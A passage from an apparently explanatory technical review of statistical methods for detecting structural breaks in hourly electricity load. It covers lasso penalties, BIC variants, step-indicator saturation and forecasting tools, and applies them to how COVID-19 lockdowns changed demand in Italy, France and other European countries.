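The BIC penalty depends on the length of the whole sample, including years that contain no information about the break. Doubling the history would raise every threshold by about 3%. The formula also uses a single $\sigma$ for all hours, although Ziel and Liu observe that load varies less at night. An irrelevant dummy for a noisy hour is therefore more likely to pass its threshold than one for a quiet hour.

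### One penalty for all the coefficients

The BIC chooses one $\lambda$ for the whole model, and the strong coefficients in the baseline influence that choice, so the lasso can't apply the threshold of 3.25 standard errors to each dummy separately.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose that all regressors are uncorrelated, that $s$ of them have strong effects, and that $p$ candidate breaks are irrelevant. Let $u$ be the penalty measured in standard errors. The lasso shrinks each strong coefficient by $u$ standard errors, which adds $u^2\sigma^2$ to the RSS. It keeps an irrelevant dummy whenever its least-squares estimate exceeds $u$ standard errors by chance. Apart from a constant, the expected score is approximately

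$$s\,u^2+p\,\mathrm{E}\big[\min(z^2,u^2)\big]+p\,P(|z|>u)\log n,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The table gives the $u$ that minimises this expression for $p = 3{,}312$ and $n = 37{,}608$.

| Strong coefficients | Penalty in standard errors | Irrelevant breaks kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | High enough to exclude everything | 0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 40 |

When more coefficients are strong, there is more to gain from lowering the penalty, which reduces the shrinkage but also lets in more noise. This may be why the lasso in Callot and Kristensen's simulations kept far more false breaks when there was a real break.

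The load model surely has many strong coefficients for the calendar and the recent past, so its penalty may be lower than the least-squares calculation implies. With a lower penalty, the model would detect smaller shifts but keep more spurious ones. The figure of 40 is not a prediction, because break dummies with neighbouring dates are highly correlated and the baseline also has irrelevant regressors, which push the penalty back up.

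### Charging for the search over dates

The threshold of 3.25 standard errors assumes a known date. An irrelevant dummy has about a 0.12% chance of exceeding it, but if the modeller tested 3,312 candidates one at a time, about four would pass by chance on average.

Segmentation methods face the same problem. Boldea and Hall review a modified BIC that charges three times as much for a break date as for a coefficient:

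$$n\log\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}+(q+3m)\log n,$$

where $q$ is now the number of coefficients and $m$ the number of break dates. A break that changes one coefficient costs $4\log n$, or 42.1, instead of 10.5. All the thresholds double, to 0.24 σ for the level, 1.2 σ for an hour of the day and 3.2 σ for an hour of the week.

The extra BIC penalty matters less when several coefficients change on the same date. A level shift and five hourly shifts that start together have a total penalty of $9\log n$. This is 1.5 times the ordinary penalty per coefficient and raises the thresholds by 22%.

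The factor of three comes from theory for breaks that shrink as the sample grows, and Boldea and Hall warn that it may be too low for large breaks. They know of no proof that the criterion finds the right number of breaks when errors are autocorrelated, though they expect it to. They cite simulations with autocorrelated errors where the criterion did better than a sequence of tests.

It isn't clear that the lasso needs this extra penalty. Segmentation estimates each regime without shrinkage, whereas the lasso's shrinkage already offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. A modeller could still add $3\log n$ to the criterion for every distinct date among the selected dummies, but this would only change the choice of $\lambda$, not remove individual false steps.

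Boldea and Hall also report that the adaptive lasso, a closely related method that penalises some coefficients more heavily than others, selects at least as many breaks as there really are. Keeping too many breaks therefore seems more likely than keeping too few.

### The extended BIC

The extended BIC is motivated by the number of possible models. As *High-dimensional variable selection via low-dimensional adaptive learning* (2019) explains, the BIC approximates a Bayesian analysis in which every model is equally probable before seeing the data. With 3,312 candidate breaks, there are 3,312 models with one break and almost 5.5 million with two. This assumption therefore makes two breaks about 1,655 times as probable as one and puts the expected number of breaks at 1,656, which is implausible for the spring of 2020.

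The extended BIC corrects for this by adding a term for the number of models of the same size:

$$n\log\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}+k\log n+2\gamma\log\binom{p}{k},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary BIC, while $\gamma = 1$ assigns the same prior probability to every number of breaks and divides it equally among the models with that many breaks.

If the extra term covers only the 3,312 candidate breaks, the penalty for the first break is $10.5 + 16.2 = 26.7$ when $\gamma = 1$. The next table compares the resulting thresholds with those of the other rules. The threshold for Nikseresht's load model, which penalises a date as much as one coefficient, lies in between.

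| Rule | Charge for one break | Level | One hour of the day | One hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC, date known | 10.5 | 0.12 σ | 0.59 σ | 1.6 σ |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 18.6 | 0.16 σ | 0.79 σ | 2.2 σ |
| Date charged as one coefficient | 21.1 | 0.17 σ | 0.84 σ | 2.3 σ |
| Extended BIC, γ = 1 | 26.7 | 0.19 σ | 0.94 σ | 2.6 σ |
| Date charged as three coefficients | 42.1 | 0.24 σ | 1.2 σ | 3.2 σ |

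Wu and Wang give the condition under which the extended BIC finds the true model in large samples. If the number of candidates grows in proportion to $n^\kappa$, then $\gamma$ must exceed $1-1/(2\kappa)$. When breaks can start in any hour of the sample, there are three candidates for every hour, so $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma$ must exceed 0.5. The ordinary BIC does not meet this condition. Restricting the break dates to a window of fixed length keeps the number of candidates the same however long the history is, which is another argument for the restriction.

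Unlike the modified BIC, this criterion is meant for regression in general. Wu and Wang suggest applying it to the models that the lasso produces at different values of $\lambda$, but caution that the true model may not be among them. It probably isn't here, because the break dummies are so highly correlated.

### Spurious breaks when errors have long memory

All these criteria treat the errors as independent. Forecast errors for electricity load often persist, however, and a long run of errors in the same direction looks much like a shift in level. Nikseresht proved in 2026 that if a series has no breaks but its errors have long memory, a BIC that treats the errors as independent finds at least one break with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Errors have long memory when the covariance between errors $j$ days apart is proportional to $j^{2d-1}$ for large $j$, with $0<d<\tfrac12$,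 so that their correlations fade slowly.

In the proof, sums of long-memory errors grow in proportion to $n^{d+1/2}$, faster than the $n^{1/2}$ of independent errors. Splitting the series at the most favourable date therefore reduces the RSS by an amount proportional to $n^{2d}$, while the BIC penalty for a break grows only as $\log n$. With $d = 0.3$, lengthening the series tenfold makes the reduction about four times as large but adds only 2.3 to $\log n$. A penalty of three or four times $\log n$ would still be too small once the series is long enough.

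Nikseresht corrects for this by estimating the breaks and the memory together. He alternates between finding the best break dates for a given degree of memory (by dynamic programming, an exact search) and re-estimating the memory for those dates. The table compares the number of breaks with and without this correction.

| Series | BIC ignoring memory | Breaks and memory estimated together |
|---|---|---|
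| New England, 2003–2017 | 6 | 4 |
| PJM (US Mid-Atlantic grid), 2017–2021 | 6 | 1 |
| Simulated, no breaks, d = 0.3 | 3.3 on average | 0.1 on average |

The uncorrected BIC chose six breaks in both real series, the most the program allowed, so it might have chosen more with a higher limit. The simulation is better evidence because the true number of breaks is known to be zero.

A lower count isn't necessarily more accurate. The corrected method found a single PJM break, in May 2019, and none in the spring of 2020. Nikseresht's separate detector for recent breaks dated a drop in PJM demand to 9 March 2020 and a recovery to 2 June. The segmentation could not have treated these 85 days as a separate regime because it required regimes of at least 90 days.

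The theorem is about dividing a series into segments with constant levels, and it too applies to the lasso only by analogy. Nikseresht dates breaks in daily average load without using past loads as regressors. Narajewski and Ziel's model includes several weeks of past loads, which should absorb much of the persistence, and its candidate breaks all lie within 46 days.

Even short-lived persistence can matter if the lags leave some of it in the errors. Suppose that errors one hour apart have a correlation of 0.3, and that the correlation fades geometrically as the gap grows. The standard error of a level shift is then 36% larger than the BIC assumes, and an irrelevant level dummy has a 1.7% chance of passing the least-squares threshold instead of 0.12%. A dummy for one hour of the day is hardly affected, because errors 24 hours apart are almost uncorrelated. Narajewski and Ziel do not report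 the autocorrelation of their residuals, so readers can't tell how much this problem affects their model.

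## Simulating electricity demand with and without the selected breaks

The break coefficients that the lasso keeps are shifts in the intercept. In a regression with lagged load, these shifts can be much smaller than the changes in load they cause. To measure those changes, Narajewski and Ziel simulate demand with and without the selected breaks.

### How a shift in the intercept grows

Let $e_t$ be the difference that a break makes to log load in hour $t$. If the intercept shifts by $\delta$ at every hour from the break date onwards, and $\phi_k$ is the coefficient on load $k$ hours earlier, then

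$$e_t=\delta+\sum_k \phi_k\,e_{t-k}.$$

In the first hour the difference is just $\delta$. After that, each hour adds $\delta$ to what the lags carry over. If the model is stable, the difference settles at a value $e^*$ that satisfies $e^*=\delta+e^*\sum_k\phi_k$, so

$$e^*=\frac{\delta}{1-\sum_k\phi_k}.$$

With a single lag and a coefficient of 0.9, the long-run effect is ten times the shift. The table shows the effects of a −0.01 shift that starts at 7 am, first as a level shift and then as a daily-profile shift that applies only at 7 am. Effects are in hundredths of log load, or roughly percent.

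| Time | Level shift | 7 am shift |
|---|---|---|
| 7 am | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| 8 am | −1.9 | −0.90 |
| 9 am | −2.7 | −0.81 |
| 10 am | −3.4 | −0.73 |
| Noon | −4.7 | −0.59 |
| 7 pm | −7.5 | −0.28 |
| 6 am the next day | −9.2 | −0.09 |
| Daily average in the long run | −10.0 | −0.42 |

The level shift reaches half its full effect after seven hours and 92% after a day. Adding lags of a day or more slows this down. Suppose the coefficients on load 1, 24 and 25 hours earlier are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.72. They add up to 0.98, so a shift of −0.002 eventually lowers log load by 0.10, fifty times the size of the shift. Only 18% of that effect appears within a day, 48% within three days, 79% within a week and 96% within two weeks.

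A multiplier this large is sensitive to the lag coefficients. If they added up to 0.975 instead of 0.98, the same shift would lower log load by 0.08, and if they added up to 0.985, by 0.13. The error should be smaller in practice, because the lasso estimates the shift and the lag coefficients together, and it tends to estimate a larger shift when it underestimates the sum of the lag coefficients. The formula is only approximate for the electricity model, because the coefficients on the most recent loads vary with the calendar.

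### How a shift at one hour affects other hours

The 7 am dummy also lowers load at 8 am by 90% as much, and some of its effect lasts into the evening. To confine the change to 7 am, the model needs a second coefficient of +0.009 at 8 am. That coefficient only cancels the effect carried over by the lag and does not indicate a rise in demand at 8 am.

Lags can also make a change that lasts several hours easier to describe. To lower log load by 0.06 from 8 am until noon, the intercept has to be 0.06 lower at 8 am, only 0.006 lower at 9, 10 and 11 am, and 0.054 higher at noon. If the lasso dropped the three small coefficients, log load would still be 0.044 lower at 11 am. Ordinary dummies therefore handle a flatter morning peak better than one would expect from the number of hours affected.

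A daily lag carries effects from one day to the next. In the example with three lags, 88% of a new shift at 7 am on Sunday reappears at 7 am on Monday, unless a Monday dummy cancels it. The coefficients are therefore hard to interpret without running the model forward.

### Two sets of 10,000 paths

Narajewski and Ziel estimate the model with all its breaks. They then simulate 10,000 paths of load from 1 March 2020 onwards and take the average as demand under the shutdowns. Next they set every break coefficient to zero, simulate another 10,000 paths, and take that average as demand without the shutdowns.

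The model simulates each path one hour at a time. It computes the next load from earlier loads, adds a random error, and uses the result as a lagged load for later hours. Ziel and Liu draw the errors from the model's past residuals. The 2020 article doesn't describe this step, but it probably draws them the same way.

The no-break scenario needs simulated past loads because the observed ones already contain the break. Suppose again that the model has a single lag with a coefficient of 0.9, and that log load has settled 0.10 below its old level. If the modeller removes the break but uses the observed load of the previous hour, the model predicts log load 0.09 below the old level. The lockdown would then seem to have lowered log load by only 0.01, a tenth of its true effect. With the three lags, the estimate would be a fiftieth of the true effect. The lockdown scenario uses simulated past loads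 too, so the two averages differ only because of the break coefficients, apart from a little simulation noise.

That noise is negligible. If single paths vary by 5% at a given hour, the average of 10,000 paths varies by 0.05%. But the simulation as described holds the coefficients at their estimated values, so even the spread of the paths does not reflect uncertainty about which breaks are real and how large they are. The article gives no intervals for the averages.

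A regression without lagged load does not need the simulation. In *Real-time estimation of the short-run impact of COVID-19 on economic activity*, Fezzi and Fanghella (2020) regress the logarithm of Italy's daily load on the day of the week, holidays, temperature and the week of the year, with an extra dummy for each week of 2020. They also set the dummies' coefficients to zero to estimate load without the pandemic, but each coefficient is already the full effect for its week. This makes their estimates a useful check on the Italian results.

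### Italy's fall and its four shutdowns

Narajewski and Ziel found that electricity demand fell after the last two of Italy's four nationwide shutdowns, which closed non-essential shops and other commercial businesses on 12 March and halted non-essential industry on 23 March. The first shutdown, of schools and universities, had no visible effect. The second, the national quarantine, began on 10 March.

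The no-break path already includes the usual spring decline in demand. Scarabaggio, Carli and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand*, show how much such corrections can matter, using data from northern Italy. Simple comparisons with earlier years had shown daily load down by more than 40%, but they estimated the largest fall at 35% using a neural network that accounts for the weather. They too found no effect from the first restrictions, which closed schools and universities in the north from 23 February, and a strong effect from the restrictions of 9 March.

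The table gives Fezzi and Fanghella's estimates for the whole country, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Week of 2020 | Effect on load | Effect if the model omits temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 4–10 March | 0% | 0% |
| 11–17 March | −8% | −8% |
| 18–24 March | −17% | −17% |
| 25–31 March | −21% | −20% |
| 1–7 April | −20% | −19% |
| 8–14 April | −23% | −23% |

These figures support the broad timing, but they can't separate the effect of the quarantine from that of the shop closures, which came only two days later. Narajewski and Ziel's hourly data can't easily do so either if demand takes several days to respond, because a fall in load after the shops closed may still have been a response to the quarantine.

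### How gradual the fall was

Narajewski and Ziel thought the gradual fall after the shops closed might be due to businesses staying open for a few days. They don't say whether they saw this fall in the observed load or in the simulated path. If it was in the simulated path, the lags could explain part of it.

Suppose load had dropped by 10% within a single hour. To reproduce this, the model with one lag needs an intercept shift of −0.10 in the first hour and only −0.01 from the next hour on. Omitting the first shift causes a large error in only one hour, because the model is fitted using observed lagged loads. Judging from how the method works, the lasso would therefore probably keep only the lasting shift of −0.01. The simulated load would then take a day or more to fall, although the true drop was immediate.

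Other evidence suggests that the fall really was at least partly gradual. Fezzi and Fanghella's regression has no lagged load, yet its estimate for 11–17 March is less than half its estimate for the following week. The halt to industry can't explain much of that difference, because it affected only the last two days of the second week. Enedis' *Analyse Mensuelle Du Bilan Électrique* (2020), a monthly report from the company that runs most of France's distribution grid, compares actual consumption with a forecast based largely on the calendar and the weather. In this comparison, the effect of the lockdown grew during the first week and was stable from the second.

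### Changes in the daily and weekly profile

Narajewski and Ziel compare profiles for the week beginning Monday 30 March, when all the major restrictions were in force. The next table summarises their findings. The article's text doesn't give a percentage fall for any country, so the last column uses weekly estimates from *Conséquences de la pandémie de coronavirus sur la consommation d’électricité européenne* (2020), a study by ElCom, the Swiss electricity regulator. The estimates come from a commercial model that uses the actual weather and is normally accurate to within 3%.

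| Country | Change in profile | Weather-adjusted fall |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Flatter morning peak, evening peak preserved, later rise on Sundays | 20–30% |
| Spain | Flatter morning peak, evening peak preserved, distinctly later rise | 15–20% |
| France | Flatter morning peak, evening peak preserved, distinctly later rise | 12–16% |
| Poland | Flatter morning peak, evening peak preserved, somewhat later rise | – |
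| Germany | Almost unchanged apart from the level, somewhat later rise | – |

In Italy, the evening peak clearly became the highest point of every day. Narajewski and Ziel attribute this to people cooking and entertaining themselves at home while offices, factories and electric public transport used less power. Enedis' figures for France fit this explanation. The company estimates that the lockdown reduced consumption by 18% among customers on the medium-voltage network and by 20% among small and medium-sized firms, but left the combined consumption of households and the smallest businesses unchanged.

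Part of the flattening arises because the model is in logarithms but the profile is drawn in gigawatts. A level shift of −20% therefore also reduces the height of each peak above the night level by 20%. The level shift can't explain why the morning peak shrank more than the evening one; that requires a change in the profile itself.

The difference between Saturday and Sunday also shrank in Italy. Obst and colleagues found the same drift towards a Saturday profile in Italy as in France. Fezzi and Fanghella found that weekday load during the lockdown was about as high as weekend load in earlier years, and that weekend load was lower still.

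The evidence for a later start on Italian Sundays, when load at 7 am was still at its night level, is weaker. The article's method section describes comparing two simulated averages, but the captions to the weekly profiles call the lockdown profile "observed". If that profile shows actual load, the Sunday result comes from a single day, 5 April. If it is a simulated average, it reflects all the Sundays since the break, but it is also affected by the coefficients the lasso dropped or shrank. *Lessons learned from Milan electric power distribution networks data analysis* (2022) found that the city's average weekend profile kept its usual shape, with two daily peaks, which could still be compatible with a morning delay of about an hour.

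The result for Germany also needs some qualification, because *Power and the Pandemic* (2020), which compares many countries, lists Germany, France and Spain among those where the daily peak moved to the late morning. In Italy it moved to the evening, as Narajewski and Ziel also found. A later peak in Germany is compatible with an almost unchanged overall profile, and Narajewski and Ziel saw signs that people there were getting up later. But if their lockdown profile is simulated, the lasso may also have missed or shrunk small hourly changes, making the German profile look more stable than it was.

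### France's early deviation and the missing temperatures

Narajewski and Ziel attribute the early fall in French load to people and companies reacting before the shutdowns began. Obst and colleagues, whose model includes temperature, give this some support. The French lockdown began at midday on 17 March, but they start their lockdown period on 16 March because behaviour had already changed by then.

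Mild weather is another possible explanation. Enedis recorded a warm spell from 9 to 20 March, with temperatures 5°C above normal on 11 March. Warm weather in March lowers French demand because it reduces electric heating. Over the month, temperatures averaged 0.4°C above normal, and Enedis estimates that the weather lowered consumption by 0.7 TWh, or about 2%. A rough calculation from these rounded figures, not made by Enedis, suggests that each extra degree lowers load by roughly 5%, so a few mild days before the lockdown could easily look like the start of a break. ElCom reports that in Switzerland, too, very mild weather had already brought demand well below normal before the restrictions of 16 March.

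The cold spell from 21 March to 2 April, which Narajewski and Ziel mention, would then have raised heating demand and hidden part of the lockdown's effect. Because the model omits temperature, the French results probably overstate the effect in mid-March and understate it at the end of the month.

Recent load can substitute for temperature when forecasting an hour ahead, but not when simulating six weeks. The average simulated demand without the breaks therefore represents roughly normal weather for the season. The break coefficients can include the effects of any unusual weather in March or April.

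To support leaving temperature out, Narajewski and Ziel cite *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues, 2018), which forecast load up to four days ahead on 100 low-voltage feeders in Bracknell, an English town. For one of the best methods, the average error was 14.6% without temperature and 15.4% with temperature forecasts. The horizon is longer than an hour, which helps Narajewski and Ziel's argument. But the study is weak support for leaving temperature out of a model of a whole country. Most of the feeders served only residential customers, 45 households on average, and the test covered 53 days in October and November. Haben and colleagues also contrast their result with high-voltage load, where temperature usually matters, and are cautious about applying it elsewhere.

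Omitting temperature seems to matter little for Italy. Dropping it from Fezzi and Fanghella's regression changes the estimates for 11 March to 14 April by less than one percentage point, perhaps because much of Italy's heating uses gas. But without temperature in the model, a dummy can pick up the effect of weather rather than a structural break. The dummy for the second week of January 2020, well before the pandemic reached Italy, is significantly positive because that week was unusually cold. When the model includes temperature, none of the dummies for the first ten weeks is significant.

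### Checks that the article does not report

The article reports no forecast errors for either the baseline or the model with breaks, an omission that Scarabaggio and colleagues also criticise. Its main check is that the simulated Italian load without breaks looks much like the previous year's load. The two differ greatly only in the week from 13 April, which Narajewski and Ziel attribute to the different date of Easter. This check shows that the model captures the ordinary seasonal pattern, but a forecast that copied the previous year's load would match it exactly.

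A more informative test would apply the same procedure to a year without a lockdown. The modeller could end the sample in mid-April 2019, allow breaks only after 1 March 2019, and see how many the lasso keeps. Simulating six weeks of load from 1 March would also show how much the no-break path usually differs from the actual load. If it was often 5% off, a French fall of 12–16% would still stand out, but a small fall or an early deviation of a few days would not.

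Scarabaggio and colleagues trained their model on data from 2015 to 2019, so the pandemic could not affect its estimates, and tested it on 15% of the observations from those years. Its average error was nearly four times that of the Italian grid operator's day-ahead forecasts, which use much more recent information. The test probably understates the model's error, because they chose the test observations at random from data at 15-minute intervals, and most had close neighbours in the training data.

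The article also doesn't list the selected breaks, so readers can't see whether the lasso dated the Italian falls near the shutdowns, whether France's early deviation comes from one break or several, or whether the German model kept any profile dummies. They also can't tell how much of the fall comes from breaks in the last days of the sample. That would matter to anyone who continued the simulation past 15 April, because the breaks never switch off. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* shows that French load, by contrast, was almost back to its old level soon after the lockdown ended.

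## Other methods for selecting from a large set of break dummies

Methods other than the lasso can also choose among thousands of break dummies, and they can select different ones from the same data. Econometricians often prefer significance tests, which let them set the false selection rate in advance. LinkedIn's forecasting software uses a lasso whose penalty varies across dummies. A Bayesian method from 2026 estimates the probability of each break.

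### Significance tests in blocks

Step-indicator saturation (saturation for short) starts with a step dummy for every observation. Castle, Doornik and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation*. Least squares can't estimate that many coefficients at once, so the method adds the dummies in blocks. The simplest version uses two:

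1. Add the dummies for the first half of the sample to the regression, and note which ones are significant, say at the 1% level.
2. Replace them with the dummies for the second half, and again note the significant ones.
3. Put all the noted dummies into one regression, and keep those that are still significant.

Least squares would also require splitting the electricity model's 3,312 candidate break dummies into at least three blocks, for example one for each type of shift. The dummies are all zero before 1 March 2020, so at most 1,104 of them (one for each later hour) can be linearly independent.

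A single round of tests in each block has little power. When a block has a dummy for every observation, each coefficient is the difference between two neighbouring observations, after accounting for the other regressors. The variance of that difference is twice the error variance, however long the shift lasts, so a shift must be about 3.8 times the error's standard deviation to have an even chance of being significant at the 1% level.

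The remedy is to remove the least significant dummy, re-estimate, and repeat. Each remaining coefficient then averages over a longer stretch of data. In simulations with 100 observations and a 2σ shift lasting 20 of them, a single round of selection kept the correct dummy in 14% of samples and step-by-step elimination kept it in 56%. Autometrics, a program that tries many blocks and many orders of elimination, kept it in 58%.

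Eliminating dummies would matter even more for hourly load, where an intercept shift of 0.2σ can eventually lower demand by 10%. A shift of this size lasting 30 days equals only 0.14 standard errors when the model includes the full block of level dummies, but 5.3 standard errors once its dummy is the only one left.

Many of the misses are small errors in the date. In a separate run with the shift of 2σ, Autometrics chose the exact date in 59% of samples and a date within three observations of it in 92%.

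Saturation can also stop a break from distorting the choice of other regressors. In one experiment, the series had a shift of 4σ and the regression included three irrelevant regressors whose paths resembled the shift. Each was significant at the 1% level in 73–87% of samples without step dummies, but in only 2–3% with saturation. An annual term in a load model could similarly absorb part of the effect of a lockdown. When there was no break and three similar regressors were relevant, saturation moderately reduced the chance of keeping each one, from about 68% to between 56% and 63%.

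### Saturation against a relative of the lasso

The 2015 article also tests least angle regression (LARS). LARS starts with all coefficients at zero and moves the coefficient of the regressor most correlated with the data. When a second regressor becomes equally correlated with what is left to explain, LARS moves both coefficients together, and it adds further regressors in the same way. With a small modification, LARS produces the lasso solution for every value of λ.

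The table shows results from 1,000 simulated series, each with 100 observations. In the last two rows, the level rises for ten observations and then returns, and does so again 50 observations later, which makes four breaks. A break counts as detected only if the method finds its exact date.

| Series | Saturation: detection rate | Saturation: false selection rate | LARS: detection rate | LARS: false selection rate |
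|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | – | 1.3% | – | 1.7% |
| One break of 2σ | 58% | – | 85% | 5.6% |
| One break of 4σ | 93% | – | nearly 100% | 5.8% |
| Four breaks of 2σ | 53% | 3.8% | 84% | 16.7% |
| Four breaks of 4σ | 91% | 1.8% | nearly 100% | 16.6% |

(The figure of 1.3% is for the two-block version with a single round of tests. The other saturation figures are for Autometrics.)

With four breaks, LARS kept about 16 false steps per series, compared with two to four for saturation. Castle and colleagues (2015) conclude that LARS is hard to use in practice because its false selection rate depends on the number of breaks, which the user doesn't know.

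In their introduction, they also argue that the lasso and LARS can miss multiple breaks, because no single step is highly correlated with a series that moves up and down several times. In the abstract, they say that saturation has a higher detection rate than the lasso. But in their tables, LARS has the higher detection rate in every comparable experiment except those where the shift lasted for a single observation. The results therefore show over-selection rather than missed breaks. Saturation might still detect more breaks than LARS at the same false selection rate, but they don't make that comparison.

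The results are also weak evidence about Narajewski and Ziel's method, because the researchers tuned LARS by cross-validation, which tends to select too many regressors. Tuning with the BIC would probably have selected fewer. Callot and Kristensen's lasso, tuned with the BIC, had a false selection rate of 6.3% with three breaks, though in a different model.

The lasso's difficulty with two successive breaks in the same direction does not seem to explain the over-selection. In another version of the experiment, the second temporary shift was a fall instead of a rise, so there were two downward steps in a row. The false selection rate for LARS stayed about the same, at 16.0–16.4%.

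### Setting the false selection rate in advance

In saturation, the significance level roughly determines the false selection rate. Nielsen and Qian (2025), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Gauge and Power of Step-Indicator Saturation*, prove this for a simplified version of the method. It fits the regression to one half of the sample and looks for breaks in the other half, then does the reverse. It reports a break wherever the residual changes from one observation to the next by more than

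$$\sqrt{2}\,\hat\sigma\,c,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of the errors and $c$ a critical value. If there are no breaks and the errors are normal, $c = 2.58$ gives a false selection rate that converges to 1% as the sample grows.

The result holds for many kinds of regressors, including past values of the series, so the user doesn't need to know much about them. But it requires independent errors with a known distribution. Load forecasts occasionally have very large errors, so with critical values from the normal distribution, saturation would probably keep too many breaks.

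Even when the assumptions hold, the number of false breaks varies. With 100 observations and a false-positive rate of 1%, the average is about one and the standard deviation is about 1.3.

A rate that suits 100 observations is too high for a long hourly series. Searching for level shifts at a 1% rate in all 37,608 hours of the electricity sample would produce about 376 false breaks. For large samples, Nielsen and Qian advise choosing the expected number of false breaks instead. If that number is one, the actual number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, with a 37% chance of no false breaks and a 26% chance of two or more. Setting the expected number to one for the electricity sample raises the critical value from 2.58 to about 4.2.

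A low rate also reduces bias. The selected steps divide the sample into segments with separate levels, and at a rate of 10% the average segment has only about ten observations. In simulations, this biased the estimated coefficient on the previous value of the series, and longer samples did not remove the bias. The bias was much smaller at a rate of 1%, and larger when the true coefficient was close to 1. Narajewski and Ziel's break window limits this risk because false breaks can divide only the last 3% of their sample.

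Nielsen and Qian also compare their simplified method with the Andrews test, a standard test for one break at an unknown date that usually excludes dates in the first and last 15% of the sample. They simulate a break of 4σ in 100 observations.

| Position of the break | Simplified saturation | Andrews test |
|---|---|---|
| After 90% of the sample | 57% | 100% |
| After 95% of the sample | 58% | 52% |
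| After 99% of the sample | 58% | 3% |

The simplified method compares only neighbouring observations, so its detection rate does not depend on where the break is. This helps at the very end of a sample but wastes information elsewhere. When a break of 2σ occurred 90% of the way through the sample, the method detected it 12% of the time, while the Andrews test detected it 89% of the time.

Comparing neighbours can also reveal a small lasting change if a short disruption accompanies it. Nielsen and Qian applied a version of the method to British labour productivity, where the usual diagnostic tests had found little wrong with a simple autoregression. They found that quarterly growth stepped up by 1.8 percentage points at the start of 2000 and stepped down by 2.0 points one quarter later. Together with a further fall in 2008, these steps imply average growth of 0.56% a quarter before 2000,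 0.37% from then until 2008 and 0.04% from 2008 until 2020.

### Different penalties for different dummies

The adaptive lasso gives each coefficient its own weight in the penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_j w_j|b_j|,\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{|\tilde b_j|},$$

where $\tilde b_j$ is an initial estimate of the coefficient. A dummy with a large initial estimate gets a small penalty. One with an initial estimate near zero gets a very large penalty and usually drops out.

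The next table shows the effect, in standard errors, when the regressors are uncorrelated and the initial estimates come from least squares. In both columns, λ removes estimates smaller than 3.25 standard errors, the BIC's threshold for a single dummy with a known date.

| Least-squares estimate | Lasso | Adaptive lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 6.75 | 8.94 |
| 20 | 16.75 | 19.47 |

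The plain lasso's shrinkage adds 10.6σ² to the residual sum of squares for each strong coefficient, which leads the BIC to choose a lower λ. The adaptive lasso shrinks large coefficients much less, so a coefficient of 20 standard errors adds only 0.28σ². This could help the BIC choose a better λ for the electricity model.

The adaptive lasso's weights depend on initial estimates, and good ones are hard to get for break dummies. Least squares has no unique solution when level, daily and weekly dummies overlap. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, has a unique solution but spreads a single break over many dates. Suppose a long series without noise falls once, and ridge regression fits a step at every date with a penalty of 100 times the sum of the squared jumps. It assigns 5.0% of the fall to the true date, 4.5% to each neighbouring date and 4.1% to each date two steps away.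 The adaptive lasso's penalty is then only about 10% higher for a neighbouring date than for the true one, but more than seven times as high for a date 20 steps away. The weights therefore help to reject distant dates but do little to distinguish adjacent ones, such as 14 and 15 March.

### Breaks in Silverkite and Prophet

LinkedIn's Silverkite algorithm uses the adaptive lasso to select changes in both trend and seasonal pattern. Hosseini and colleagues chose it because the plain lasso has to shrink the important breaks too much to remove the others. For the trend, Silverkite first averages the data over several days or a week so that short disturbances don't look like breaks. It then fits a yearly pattern and a grid of possible slope changes, computes the weights from an initial fit, and fits the adaptive lasso. If two selected breaks are too close together, it can drop the smaller one.

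Its seasonal breaks are the nearest equivalent to Narajewski and Ziel's profile shifts in software that companies use for routine forecasting. Silverkite describes the daily pattern with sine and cosine waves. For each candidate date $\tau$, it adds a second copy of every wave that starts on that date:

$$\mathbf{1}\{t>\tau\}\sin\frac{2\pi k\,h(t)}{24},\qquad \mathbf{1}\{t>\tau\}\cos\frac{2\pi k\,h(t)}{24},\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

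where $h(t)$ is the time of day in hours. Weekly and yearly patterns work in the same way.

In an example with hourly bicycle rentals, Hosseini and colleagues use $K = 12$ for the daily pattern. With a level shift, the waves can then reproduce any change in a 24-hour profile, as 24 hourly dummies can. The waves are better suited to broad, smooth changes, such as a morning dip, which need only a few of them. A change at 7 am alone needs 22 wave coefficients and a level shift, but only one hourly dummy. Hosseini and colleagues write in their 2022 paper that Silverkite can also use hour-of-day categories for the seasonal pattern, which would make its breaks very similar to daily-profile shifts.

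They also considered a group lasso, which keeps or drops all the waves for a given date and period together. They found that penalising each wave separately makes the pattern change more smoothly and still removes enough waves.

Silverkite differs from the electricity model in how it sets λ. The bicycle example uses one thousandth of the smallest penalty that would remove every regressor. The user can change this value, but Silverkite does not choose it with a criterion such as the BIC. Silverkite then passes the selected breaks to a separate forecasting model, usually a ridge regression, which re-estimates their sizes. Shrinkage at the selection stage therefore matters less than it would for Narajewski and Ziel. However, the example excludes seasonal breaks in the last 365 days, and with that setting Silverkite could not have detected a new daily profile in March 2020.

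Facebook's Prophet restrains its 25 candidate slope changes with a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes their likely sizes before the model sees the data. The prior for each change $b$ is a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|b|/a}$ and peaks sharply at zero. If the errors are normal with variance σ², the most probable coefficients minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t e_t^2+\frac{1}{a}\sum_j|b_j|,$$

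where $e_t$ is the error at time $t$. As far as the slope changes are concerned, this is a lasso with the same penalty for each of them. The user sets the scale $a$, which is 0.05 by default, and a larger value allows more and bigger changes.

Prophet searches for breaks only in the trend, so it would not find a later start on Sundays. Hosseini and colleagues add that Prophet has no built-in autoregressive terms, which makes its short-term forecasts less accurate.

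### The probability of a break

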